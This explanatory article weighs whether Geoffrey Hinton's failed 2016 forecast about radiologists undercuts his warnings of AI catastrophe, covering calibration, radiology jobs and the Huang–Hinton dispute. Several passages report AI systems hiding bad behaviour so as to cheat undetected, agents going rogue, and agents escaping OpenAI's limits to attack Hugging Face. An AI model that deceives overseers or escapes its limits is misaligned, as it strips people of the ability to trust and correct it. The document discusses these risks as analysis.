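# Failed AI Predictions and the Credibility of Scientists' Risk Warnings

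## What do AI scientists warn of, and how are failed predictions used against them?

Several of the scientists who did most to create modern artificial intelligence (AI) now warn that it could cause a catastrophe, even one that kills everyone. Critics often reply that these scientists, or their field, have made confident predictions about AI before and been wrong. This reply relies on the argument from failed predictions, which is that a warning deserves less belief because its author, the author's field or warnings of that kind have been wrong in the past.

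On September 9, 2026, the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, about the claim that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Hinton said a 10% chance was "not an unreasonable estimate", though "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026). Two weeks later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such talk irresponsible in a podcast interview. Huang pointed out that Hinton had once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, as Dina (2026) reported in *'Don't ship the product'*. Hinton gave that advice in 2016, when he expected AI to read medical scans better than radiologists within about five years, and hospitals are still training them.

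### The warnings and the people behind them

Hinton has given figures like this for years and has never claimed a method for them. In 2024 he said that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he usually gave 10% to 20% to allow for colleagues who thought the danger smaller. In a 2025 interview covered in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he said that the chance of AI taking control was very likely above 1% and very likely below 99%, and offered 10% to 20% as a "wild guess". According to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026), he used the same phrase on CNN in August 2026 because there is too little evidence to calculate anything precise. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the *Newsnight* interview, adds that Hinton thought it would be foolish to put the risk at only 1%. It also reports that he had once placed the catastrophe 30 to 50 years away, then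 10 to 20, and now thought it might come within ten years or less. He therefore treats the 10% as a rough figure, though he is firm that the risk is not negligible.

Reports also differ on what Hinton's percentage refers to. Scribner describes it as the chance of societal collapse, Fortune as the chance that AI takes over, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) as the chance of human extinction. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, also describes it as the chance of extinction, but over "the coming decades", whereas *Newsnight* had asked about one decade. AI could take control without killing everyone, and a 10% chance within ten years is a good deal worse than a 10% chance within thirty. Anyone who wants to hold Hinton to the number therefore has to specify the outcome and the time period.

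Hinton argues that when people give an AI system a goal, it works out intermediate goals, or subgoals, for reaching it. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not human well-being. A system might therefore arrive at subgoals that include getting people out of the way, even if no one meant any harm. It would not need a body to act on them. Hinton told the BBC that such a system could launch devastating cyberattacks or cause "complete chaos just by talking to people".

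Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In a blog post of September 11, 2026, summarised by the Chinese journalist 董 in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, Bengio wrote that today's AI is already skilled enough at hacking and persuasion to do serious harm. He added that recent incidents showed AI systems planning over days or weeks. He also suspected that developers' attempts to correct bad behaviour may only be hiding it, because they end up rewarding systems that cheat without getting caught. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, has long argued that a very capable machine with a badly specified objective will pursue it in ways that harm people.

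In May 2023 all three signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. It doesn't give a probability or a date.

The names under such a statement matter because most people cannot assess the case for themselves. Judging whether an AI system is likely to develop dangerous subgoals requires knowing a lot about how developers train these systems, and the researchers who do know this disagree. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the fear of extinction is misguided. Voters and senators have to rely on other signs, such as whether the speaker has done important work in the field, whether other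 experts agree, and whether the speaker stands to gain or has been right before. A Nobel Prize shows that someone has done important work, but not that their past predictions were accurate. Non-specialists can check some of those predictions themselves, for example by finding out whether hospitals still employ radiologists.

The lay audience has also grown. In the week of the *Newsnight* interview, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, backed it with his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Axios noted that inside a laboratory, a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas the public interprets it as it would the same figure about an aircraft. Most people who saw the number that week could assess it only by judging the credibility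 of the people who gave it.

### Forecasts, warnings and calibration

The radiology remark is a different kind of statement from the 10%, and it combined two forecasts. Hinton's expectation that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years was a capability forecast, a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. His advice to stop training radiologists also assumed that hospitals would soon need no new ones. That is a deployment forecast, a claim about how much people will use AI or how many workers it will replace by a given date, and it can fail even if the capability arrives on time.

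A risk warning is a claim that a harm is probable enough to call for action, and it often comes with no date. The 2023 statement is a clear example. Hinton considers his own estimate a warning of this kind. In October 2026, he responded to Huang through the Guardian that he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk. Constantin quotes him as saying that if you were told a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

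The comparison is right that a chance of crashing well below 50% is reason enough to stay off a bus, even for someone who doesn't predict that it will crash. It is weaker as support for the number itself, because a bus company can work out how often its buses crash from many thousands of past journeys, while nobody has a record of past encounters with machines cleverer than people. Huang's complaint that the 10% is "not grounded on science" therefore has some force, and Hinton partly concedes it by calling his estimate a "wild guess". But Huang thinks that people without evidence for a number should stop giving one, whereas Hinton thinks that people who cannot rule out a disaster of this size should prepare for it.

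Some past forecasts are still relevant to judging a warning. Hinton's warning depends on a forecast that machines "may soon be smarter than us". If AI progress stalled in 2027, an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 would have been too high for that reason alone, so a habit of expecting capabilities too early would be relevant to judging that estimate.

Still, a dated forecast can be proved wrong more clearly than a probability estimate. If someone says that machines will do a certain thing by 2021, and in 2022 they cannot, the forecast was wrong, though people may still argue about its wording. An estimate of a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2036 is compatible with either outcome. If the catastrophe happened, there might be nobody left to check the estimate. If humanity survived, that would be only weak evidence against the estimate, because it already implied a 90% chance of survival.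 Suppose a person starts out evenly split between two views, that the risk is 10% and that there is no risk. The probability of survival is 0.9 on the first view and 1 on the second, so after humanity survives, the person's belief in the first should fall from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1), or about 47%.

A sceptic who finds this suspiciously convenient for the person giving the estimate can apply a standard test by checking that person's calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Of fifty claims that a person makes at 80%, about forty should come true. If only twenty-five do, the person is overconfident, and listeners should mark down that person's next "80%". Claims made at 10% should come true about one time in ten.

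Checking a forecaster's calibration requires many claims. A person who gave ten unrelated warnings, each with a true probability of 10%, would still have about a 35% chance of seeing none of them come true (0.9 to the tenth power). It would take twenty-nine such warnings for that chance to fall below 5%. Hinton has repeated a single estimate of this kind many times, so nobody can check his calibration on it.

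People can check Hinton's record on other subjects, which includes the radiology forecast. A failed forecast should hurt a forecaster's credibility more if it was made confidently. But a track record consists of all of a person's past forecasts whose outcomes are now clear, hits as well as misses, and Hinton's has at least one very large hit. He spent decades working on neural networks when much of the field thought them a dead end, and nearly all of today's AI runs on them.

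### The argument, its versions and its conclusions

Critics seldom spell out the argument from failed predictions. In full it would go something like this:

1. The speaker has made predictions about AI that turned out to be wrong.
2. A person whose predictions on a subject turned out wrong is less likely to be right in further claims of the same sort.
3. The warning of catastrophe is a claim of the same sort.
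4. Therefore the warning deserves less belief than it would if the speaker had a better record.

The first premise is a historical claim, and it is easy to overstate. Huang said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong," but Hinton was right about neural networks. The second is a sensible rule of thumb, but how much a failed prediction reduces a person's credibility depends on why it failed. Misjudging how fast hospitals change shows ignorance of hospitals, whereas being sure of something on little evidence is a habit that carries over to other subjects. The argument depends most on the third premise, which gets the least defence. If forecasts about jobs and warnings about loss of control require different knowledge, the conclusion does not follow even if the first two premises are true.

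The argument comes in three versions, according to whose record it uses. The narrowest uses one person's record: Hinton was wrong about radiologists, so he may be wrong about extinction. Even if this is a good reason to doubt Hinton, it weakens other scientists' warnings only to the extent that their views depend on one another. They do somewhat. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% was a compromise with the views of people he knew, so his figure and theirs are not fully independent, and a long list of similar estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. But the scientists have separate records, and a critic would have to check each one. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, has warned for years that AI might take over, but he had long expected the technology to advance fairly gradually, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction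 warning* (2026). He now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

A second version of the argument is that AI researchers as a field have been promising human-level machines since the 1950s and have never delivered them on time. This argument applies to Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Christiano alike, whatever each of them has said before. But the famous errors of the early decades were mostly predictions of too much too soon. If researchers today have the same bias, dangerous AI will arrive later than they think, but it will not be any safer.

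The broadest version of the argument is that people have always foretold catastrophe and the world is still here. Huang came close to it when he said of AI "doomers" in general that "their track record is horrible". The reference class, meaning the set of past cases to which one compares a new case, is now all warnings of disaster, which might include nuclear war, overpopulation and the end of the world. Part of the argument's appeal is that a critic can make it without knowing anything about AI. It depends heavily on which warnings the critic includes. It also depends on counting only false alarms, where the danger did not exist, and leaving out dangers that people averted or that have not yet had time to appear.

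In all three versions, people draw two different conclusions. The weak one is that listeners should defer less to the speaker, and the strong one is that the danger is not real. If premises 1 to 3 hold, they support the weak conclusion, and Hinton partly grants it in his remarks about guessing. The strong conclusion also requires the premise that the speaker's word was the only reason to believe in the danger.

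For some listeners that may be true. Someone who accepted the 10% on trust from Hinton and then stops trusting him has no estimate left, which is different from having an estimate of zero. But they can consult other evidence. In his October reply, Hinton pointed to AI agents that go rogue and learn to talk to one another, which people had dismissed as science fiction a few years earlier. "And it's all happened," he said. The Guardian reported the remark alongside that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits. How relevant that attack is to the risk of extinction is open to dispute, but its relevance does not depend on whether Hinton was right about radiologists.

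## What did Geoffrey Hinton predict about radiologists, and what happened?

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. In 2016 Hinton said that anyone doing this job was "like the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff", meaning the cartoon coyote who falls only when he looks down. According to the Australian magazine Inside Story, which gives the fullest version of his remarks, he went on to say that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning, the kind of AI that runs on large neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

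People who quote Hinton's forecast often leave out that he said it might take ten years rather than five. *Premature Autopsy*, an excerpt from Wachter's 2026 book on AI in healthcare, quotes the remark at length but drops the mention of ten years, and *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) mentions only the five. The omission is a little unfair to Hinton, since the five years ended in 2021 and the ten only in late 2026. But he mentioned ten years as a possible delay, and he thought even that would not change his advice.

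Accounts of the setting differ. In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton said he hadn't thought of the remark as a public statement: "It was just a lecture at a hospital." The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers Hinton saying it on stage beside the AI researchers Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, with no one objecting. The podcast Data Skeptic identifies the event as a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, and Quartz's *Will Nvidia kill the radiology stars* places it in Toronto. The video of the remark that Gans links to shows the conference, though Hinton may have said something similar at a hospital as well.

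Hinton's remark predicted what AI would be able to do and how it would be deployed, and it also gave advice. These three parts fared differently. Gans points out that only the prediction about diagnosis was within Hinton's expertise.

| Claim | After five years (2021) | After ten years (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI will read scans better than radiologists | Wrong, except for some single findings in tests | Partly right: in one test, a model beat most radiologists at reading abdominal CT scans |
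| Deployment: hospitals will not need radiologists | Wrong | Wrong: the US has more radiologists than in 2016, and too few |
| Advice: stop training radiologists | Bad advice | Bad advice |

### Can AI read scans better than radiologists?

AI had beaten radiologists at some narrow tasks well before 2021. CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But it was built for that one task, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. Mousa also reports that the accuracy of such models could drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, partly because hospitals use different equipment and record data differently. A radiologist told her that one model mistook surgical staples for bleeding. The five-year forecast failed by any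 ordinary reading of "do better than radiologists".

Radiology models remained limited to single tasks for most of the decade. When Mousa wrote in September 2025, most still detected one finding in one type of image, and a hospital would have needed dozens of them to cover a day's work.

RADAR, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba's research institute built with a hospital in Hangzhou, has since gone much further. Its developers published it in *Science* on September 18, 2026. According to their summary, *RADAR*, they trained it on more than 400,000 abdominal CT examinations and the doctors' reports on them. It divides the abdomen into 18 anatomical structures and matches each with the relevant part of the report, so it learns to recognise 146 findings without anyone labelling the images by hand.

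The results appear in 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title begins "Hinton was wrong!" The developers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a scan with a given condition than to one without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. RADAR averaged 0.913 in an internal test of 39,160 cases and about 0.895 at eight other medical centres. The developers also compared it with 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, and only three, all senior doctors, had a higher average accuracy.

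This is the strongest evidence that Hinton's capability forecast came true within ten years, but it covers only one region of the body and one type of scan. A model with an AUC of 0.9 can also make many mistakes when it checks for 146 conditions at once. If it wrongly flagged each condition in 5% of the patients who don't have it, a healthy patient would get about seven false findings (5% of 146), and someone would have to rule them out.

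Reading tests are also an imperfect guide to hospital work. Mousa cites a study that found almost no correlation between how accurately 27 mammographers read breast X-rays in a test set and how accurately they read them for real patients. If test scores reveal so little about individual doctors, beating 23 doctors on a test is weaker evidence than it sounds. Real examinations also contain more information. A contrast-enhanced CT often includes several series of images, taken at different stages as dye moves through the body, but *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation* (2026), an outside evaluation of RADAR, notes that the model accepts only one series at a time.

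Some models may also get the right answer for the wrong reason. *ORGANIC-3D* (Fayad and Mei, 2026) tested leading CT models by digitally erasing an organ from a scan and checking whether the model withdrew its findings about that organ. The best existing model withdrew only 69% of them, so it still reported problems in an organ that was no longer in the scan. Fayad and Mei then trained a new model on edited scans, and it withdrew 96% to 99%, which suggests that developers can correct much of this fault.

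Most of the evidence from actual patients is about AI working with doctors. Wachter describes a Swedish trial, published in 2023, that randomly assigned about 80,000 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI read it first, then one radiologist signed off on the scans that looked harmless and two radiologists read the suspicious ones. Screening with AI found 20% more cancers with 44% less reading by radiologists. In *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (2026), doctors working with AI found 51 liver lesions that had been missed, 15 of them malignant. That trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these a second doctor would have found.

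By late 2026, AI could match or beat most specialists at some important kinds of scan reading, as Hinton expected. His estimate of five years was too short, but ten years was roughly right, at least for tasks like these. Nobody has shown an AI system that beats radiologists across all the scans they read.

### What happened to radiologists' jobs?

Hinton's deployment forecast was much less accurate. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Radiologists' average salary rose 9% in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Lohr found that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital system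 that has invested heavily in AI, had grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400.

Mousa reports that training also expanded, with American programmes offering a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. The official US projection is that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations, according to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years, as Stempniak reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. These projections depend on many assumptions about AI and could fail as Hinton's prediction did, so they are less certain than the figures for the past decade.

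Britain was short of radiologists even before Hinton's five years had passed. *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology* cites an estimated deficit of 1,000 consultants in the National Health Service, where imaging was growing by 3.2% a year.

Some reports confuse radiologists with radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners and don't need a medical degree. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) describes a shortage of about 600 technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, where their median pay is about $142,000. Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret images, so a shortage of technologists isn't evidence against it. At most, the shortage suggests that demand for scans is high.

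### Why did employment grow?

One reason AI has not replaced radiologists is that they do more than read scans. They also decide how to carry out examinations, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and sometimes perform procedures. Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The share varies a lot between jobs, however. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies in a single night shift. AI that reads scans well is a far greater threat to jobs like that.

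Even interpreting a scan takes more than the image. Wachter recalls that in the early years of AIDS, a faint smudge on a chest X-ray could be read as normal in one patient and as a sign of a deadly pneumonia in another, depending on what the doctor knew about them. Radiologists also compare new scans with old ones, which may be of a different type and taken several years earlier. An AI system could learn to do this, but it would need access to the patient's records as well as skill at recognising patterns.

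Demand for scans can also rise when reading them gets cheaper or faster. Economists call demand elastic when it responds strongly to a change in price, and a long wait for results is a kind of price too. *Astra* (2026), a paper on an AI model that drafts CT reports, gives an average of 20 minutes to produce one report. It found that the model made drafting chest CT reports 29.6% faster, and RADAR cut reading time by a similar 30.7%. Suppose a hospital reads 1,000 CT scans a week, and AI reduces the time for each from 20 minutes to 14:

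- Before AI, the reading takes 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 minutes.
- With AI and the same number of scans, it takes 1,000 × 14 = 14,000 minutes, so the hospital needs 30% less of its radiologists' reading time.
- With AI and 1,600 scans, it takes 1,600 × 14 = 22,400 minutes, so the hospital needs 12% more reading time than before.

The break-even point is about 1,430 scans (20,000 ÷ 14). If faster reading leads doctors to order at least 43% more scans, radiologists spend at least as much time reading as before.

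Something like this happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Mousa reports that radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year, and that no radiologists lost their jobs. Imaging use per 1,000 insured Americans rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. Scanners also got faster in those years, so digital images weren't the only cause.

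It is less clear that AI has had the same effect. Reading is only part of the cost of a scan. If it made up a third, a 30% saving on reading would make the scan only 10% cheaper, and the number of scans would have to rise by 43% to keep radiologists as busy as before. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, when AI was saving most radiologists little time. A 2024 investigation that Mousa cites estimated that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all. An ageing population and wider health insurance probably explain much of the growth in demand. Elastic demand may protect radiologists' jobs more in the future than it has so far.

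Rules on approval, payment and liability would have kept radiologists in work even if the technology had been better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) readily clears software that assists a doctor, and about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI medical devices it had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. According to Mousa, the FDA also requires proof that software working without a doctor will reject scans it cannot read reliably, such as blurred ones. Wachter says developers generally need a separate approval for each diagnosis, which may cost more than $1 million. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

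Hospitals also need someone to pay for mistakes. A fault in widely used software could harm thousands of patients before anyone notices, far more than a careless radiologist would. Malpractice insurers therefore often refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, and one sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Mousa argues that without cover for unreviewed diagnoses, hospitals cannot afford to let software sign reports.

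There was already some evidence in 2016 that good test results might not carry over to hospitals. The FDA approved an early form of computer-aided mammography in 1998, after promising trials, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 found that clinics using the software carried out 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Deep learning is much better than those programs were, but they disappointed in clinics partly because doctors reacted badly to their advice.

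Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that if AI found 95% of lung nodules and radiologists found 90%, a radiologist would still catch some of the nodules the AI missed. That is a reason to keep both, but only if the radiologist can tell when the AI is wrong. One study found that even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms after seeing incorrect AI predictions. Employers might one day conclude that doctors who check the AI's work add more errors than they remove.

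### Was Hinton wrong only about timing?

Hinton has revised the forecast at least three times. According to The New Republic, he said in 2023 that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, which moved the date to between 2033 and 2038. If RADAR's results hold up and extend to other scans, it may happen sooner than that.

In May 2025 Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had been thinking only of image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists together to do most image interpretation within a few years, and thought this would make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

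Hinton went further in the June 2026 interview with Big Technology, where he called the forecast "a bad prediction" and said he had overlooked elastic demand and known too little about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student with a medical degree who didn't much like people and had found work that consisted only of interpreting scans. Hinton still thought that AI would eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists advising on a few tricky cases. When asked whether there would be fewer radiologists than today, he said, "I don't know for sure."

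"Wrong on timing" fairly describes Hinton's forecast of what AI would be able to do. AI has become much better at reading scans since 2016, and the best results came near the end of the longer period he allowed, but he was badly overconfident about his five-year estimate.

The number of radiologists grew after Hinton's 2016 forecast, and so did their pay, so the defense that he had the direction right and the speed wrong fits jobs poorly. Wachter suspects that medicine will ultimately need fewer radiologists, or perhaps the same number to handle far more scans, and thinks job losses may come over several decades. But defending the 2016 forecast on these grounds replaces it with a much weaker one, because a forecast that jobs will disappear someday, with no date attached, can never be proved wrong.

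Hinton's remark about deep learning doing better than radiologists can be read as being only about image analysis, but his advice to "stop training radiologists" rested on his deployment forecast, so its timing mattered. A radiologist in training explains in The New Republic that American radiologists spend five years in hospital training after medical school, then one or two more on a subspecialty. If programmes had stopped taking new graduates in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have started to run out around 2022. Hospitals would have lost them years before RADAR existed, and RADAR can't do the rest of their work.

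Hinton's 2026 account is therefore better than his 2025 account. In it, he identifies errors about economics and the job itself, both unrelated to how fast AI improves. He could have discovered both by asking people who ran radiology departments. Matthew Callstrom, the head of radiology at the Mayo Clinic, told Lohr that he and his colleagues had never expected AI to replace them because they "knew how hard it is". Gans found the forecast compelling when he heard it. He and his co-authors then researched radiologists' work for their book *Prediction Machines* and identified five roles that humans would keep, at least in the short and medium term.

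Others made the same mistake as Hinton. *An evaluation of information online on artificial intelligence in medical imaging* records that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla said in 2017 that radiologists would be obsolete in five years. In 2016, a speaker at a radiologists' conference had given them four or five years. Overconfidence about radiology was common among people who weren't radiologists, whether or not they knew much about AI.

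### Did the advice do any harm?

Training programmes didn't follow Hinton's advice, but some students may have. According to Wachter, graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of American radiology training places in 2020, because many students had decided the career was too risky. By 2024 the number of US students choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled. The New Republic writer also knew at least a few people who had picked other careers because of such predictions, and *An evaluation of information online* cites studies in which medical students were less likely to consider radiology because of AI.

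It is hard to tell how much of this Hinton caused, since students were hearing the same thing from Khosla and many articles. The 41% also reflects who filled the places, not how many stayed empty, because graduates of foreign medical schools could take them too. The likely harm is that for a few years some able students avoided a profession that needed them. The harm would have been much worse if hospitals had acted on Hinton's prediction. A radiologist who was finishing his training in 2016 said in a Gresham College lecture that "we'd be in a real mess" without new radiologists.

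A halt to training would also have deprived hospitals of people who could check the AI. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the hospital that helped build RADAR, told 新智元 that junior doctors using AI could write reports almost as good as a senior doctor's, but returned to their old level without it. She wants doctors to read each scan themselves before they see what the AI found.

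Hinton's forecast did some good at the Mayo Clinic. Lohr reports that it helped prompt the radiology department to set up a group in 2016 to study how AI might affect its work. The department now has a 40-person AI team. One tool it helped develop measures kidney volume instantly, saving a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes each time.

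## Who cites failed predictions against AI warnings, and does it lower trust?

Critics use Hinton's radiology forecast against two claims: that AI will destroy jobs and that it could destroy humanity. The forecast was about a job, so it is much more relevant to the first claim. But people who cite it often conflate the two, and Huang is the most prominent of them.

### Job losses

In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a mine. A canary can die for reasons other than gas, so its death proves little, but a live canary is good evidence that the air is safe. Similarly, a fall in the number of radiologists would not have shown that AI would take everyone else's job, because reading scans suits AI unusually well. But if AI has not displaced people from a job this exposed, it is less likely to displace them from less exposed jobs. Gans calls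 this signal imperfect but very informative, and he applies it only to forecasts about work.

Radiologists had some protection that other workers lack. American hospitals need a doctor's signature on a scan to get paid and insured, but advertisements don't need a licensed person's approval. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was helping to eliminate a net 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affected most, such as marketing, graphic design and customer service. The survival of radiologists' jobs is therefore better evidence about other licensed professions than about work in those industries.

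Huang used the radiologists as an example in a July 2026 talk at Startup School, an event that the start-up investor Y Combinator runs. He argued that a job's purpose involves many tasks, so software can take over tasks without ending the job. When scans take less time, hospitals with a backlog can treat more patients, and then they need more staff. Huang expects the same for programmers, because companies have more ideas than they can build. Hinton now says he overlooked much the same point about demand.

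Some AI executives have moved towards Huang's view. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that half of all junior office jobs might disappear within one to five years, but has since backed away from that warning. One of the figures Quiroz-Gutierrez cites in support of Huang is that the number of practising radiologists grew by about 12% between 2010 and 2022. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of that period came before Hinton's forecast and AI did little for most radiologists during the rest of it. Huang himself conceded in January 2026 that some jobs would disappear altogether.

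The conservative outlet Townhall published *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) on September 10, the day after Hinton's *Newsnight* interview. Bolt writes that Hinton admits his job predictions were wrong, and concludes that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs. One profession is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The Decoder concludes more modestly that AI researchers should avoid sweeping predictions about professions they may not fully understand.

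The argument from failed predictions is fairly strong against forecasts of mass unemployment. Hinton was wrong because he didn't know what the job involved or how demand would respond. Anyone who infers job losses directly from AI's test performance may be making the same mistake.

### Extinction

In The New Republic in October 2024, the month Hinton won the Nobel Prize, a radiologist in training named Byju connected the forecast with Hinton's later warnings. Byju found it "telling" that Hinton had moved on from radiologists to warning about threats to human existence. This is an argument from one person's record. Byju doesn't state the inference, but presumably it is that Hinton is habitually alarmed and has merely found a bigger subject. Byju also complained that people can keep updating gloomy predictions however often they fail.

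He wrote that he was "not in a position to disprove" Hinton, and he did not claim that the danger was unreal. He also thought that jokes about AI's failures were as silly as predictions that it would replace everyone. Radiology Business covered the essay under the headline *Radiology resident thumbs nose at Nobel Prize winner*, which was more combative than the essay deserved.

The argument became much more common in September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Unlike Hinton's usual warnings, some of Coxon's included dates. He said that under the most aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Critics will be able to cite these claims if the dates pass without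 disaster, although both were only about what could happen.

Huang had already rejected such warnings. In July 2026, without mentioning Hinton, he told Axios that the end of humanity and the loss of half of American jobs were both "complete nonsense", and urged policymakers not to restrict AI because of scenarios that had not materialised (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*). In September he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) reported that he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. A few days later, he brought up Hinton's advice about radiologists in his interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times.

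Huang made several objections to Hinton's 10% figure in that interview. One was that it has no scientific basis. Scribner quotes him as saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." A Chinese report on the dispute by 凤凰网 adds that Huang regards the figure as one famous scientist's intuition and thinks it misleads the public because it looks authoritative. This is his best point, and it would be just as strong if Hinton had been right about radiologists.

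He also said that such predictions do harm, for example by discouraging young people from going to college. The dip in American students choosing radiology gives this some support. The harm is a reason to be careful about issuing warnings, but it isn't evidence that this one is mistaken, since a true warning can also do harm.

Huang exaggerated Hinton's forecast. Hinton said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. According to 凤凰网, Huang said Hinton had predicted that AI would completely replace them within five. Other critics exaggerate the forecast in the same way, and their version is further from what happened than the real one.

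Huang's claim that all of Hinton's predictions have failed also contradicts what Huang himself said six months earlier. In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, quoted in Lockwood's notes, Huang said of the prediction that AI would take over the study of scans, "Well, they were absolutely right," and called computer vision "completely superhuman". That overstates what AI can do across radiology, but it gives Hinton credit for the capability forecast. Huang relies on the distinction between capability and deployment when he argues that AI is good for jobs, but he ignored it when he attacked Hinton's credibility.

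Although he rejects the probability, his practical views are closer to Hinton's than his language suggests. According to Dina, he told Klein that if laboratories could not contain their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". He also supported outside safety auditors and expected laboratories to shift most of their effort from building capabilities to checking them.

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill made a more careful version of Huang's argument. Huang only says that Hinton was wrong before, while Cantrill (2026), in *Fool's Expertise*, tries to explain why the same error would carry over to extinction. He argues that Hinton misjudged radiology because he knew about neural networks but not about radiologists' work, and that Hinton's warnings of catastrophe have the same fault. Catastrophes, he says, usually result from a long series of causes in several fields,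 so understanding one cause isn't enough. He compares them to air accidents, which American investigators examine in teams that combine many specialities. In his view, people who fear that AI will make a new pathogen should ask experts on making viruses, and people who fear that it will seize nuclear weapons should ask experts on those weapons.

Unlike Huang's remark, this argument gives a reason to think that the forecast and the warning are the same sort of claim. It works best against detailed stories about how AI would kill people. It works less well against the claim that AI systems may pursue goals nobody intended and evade control, because that part of the warning is about neural networks, on which Hinton is an expert.

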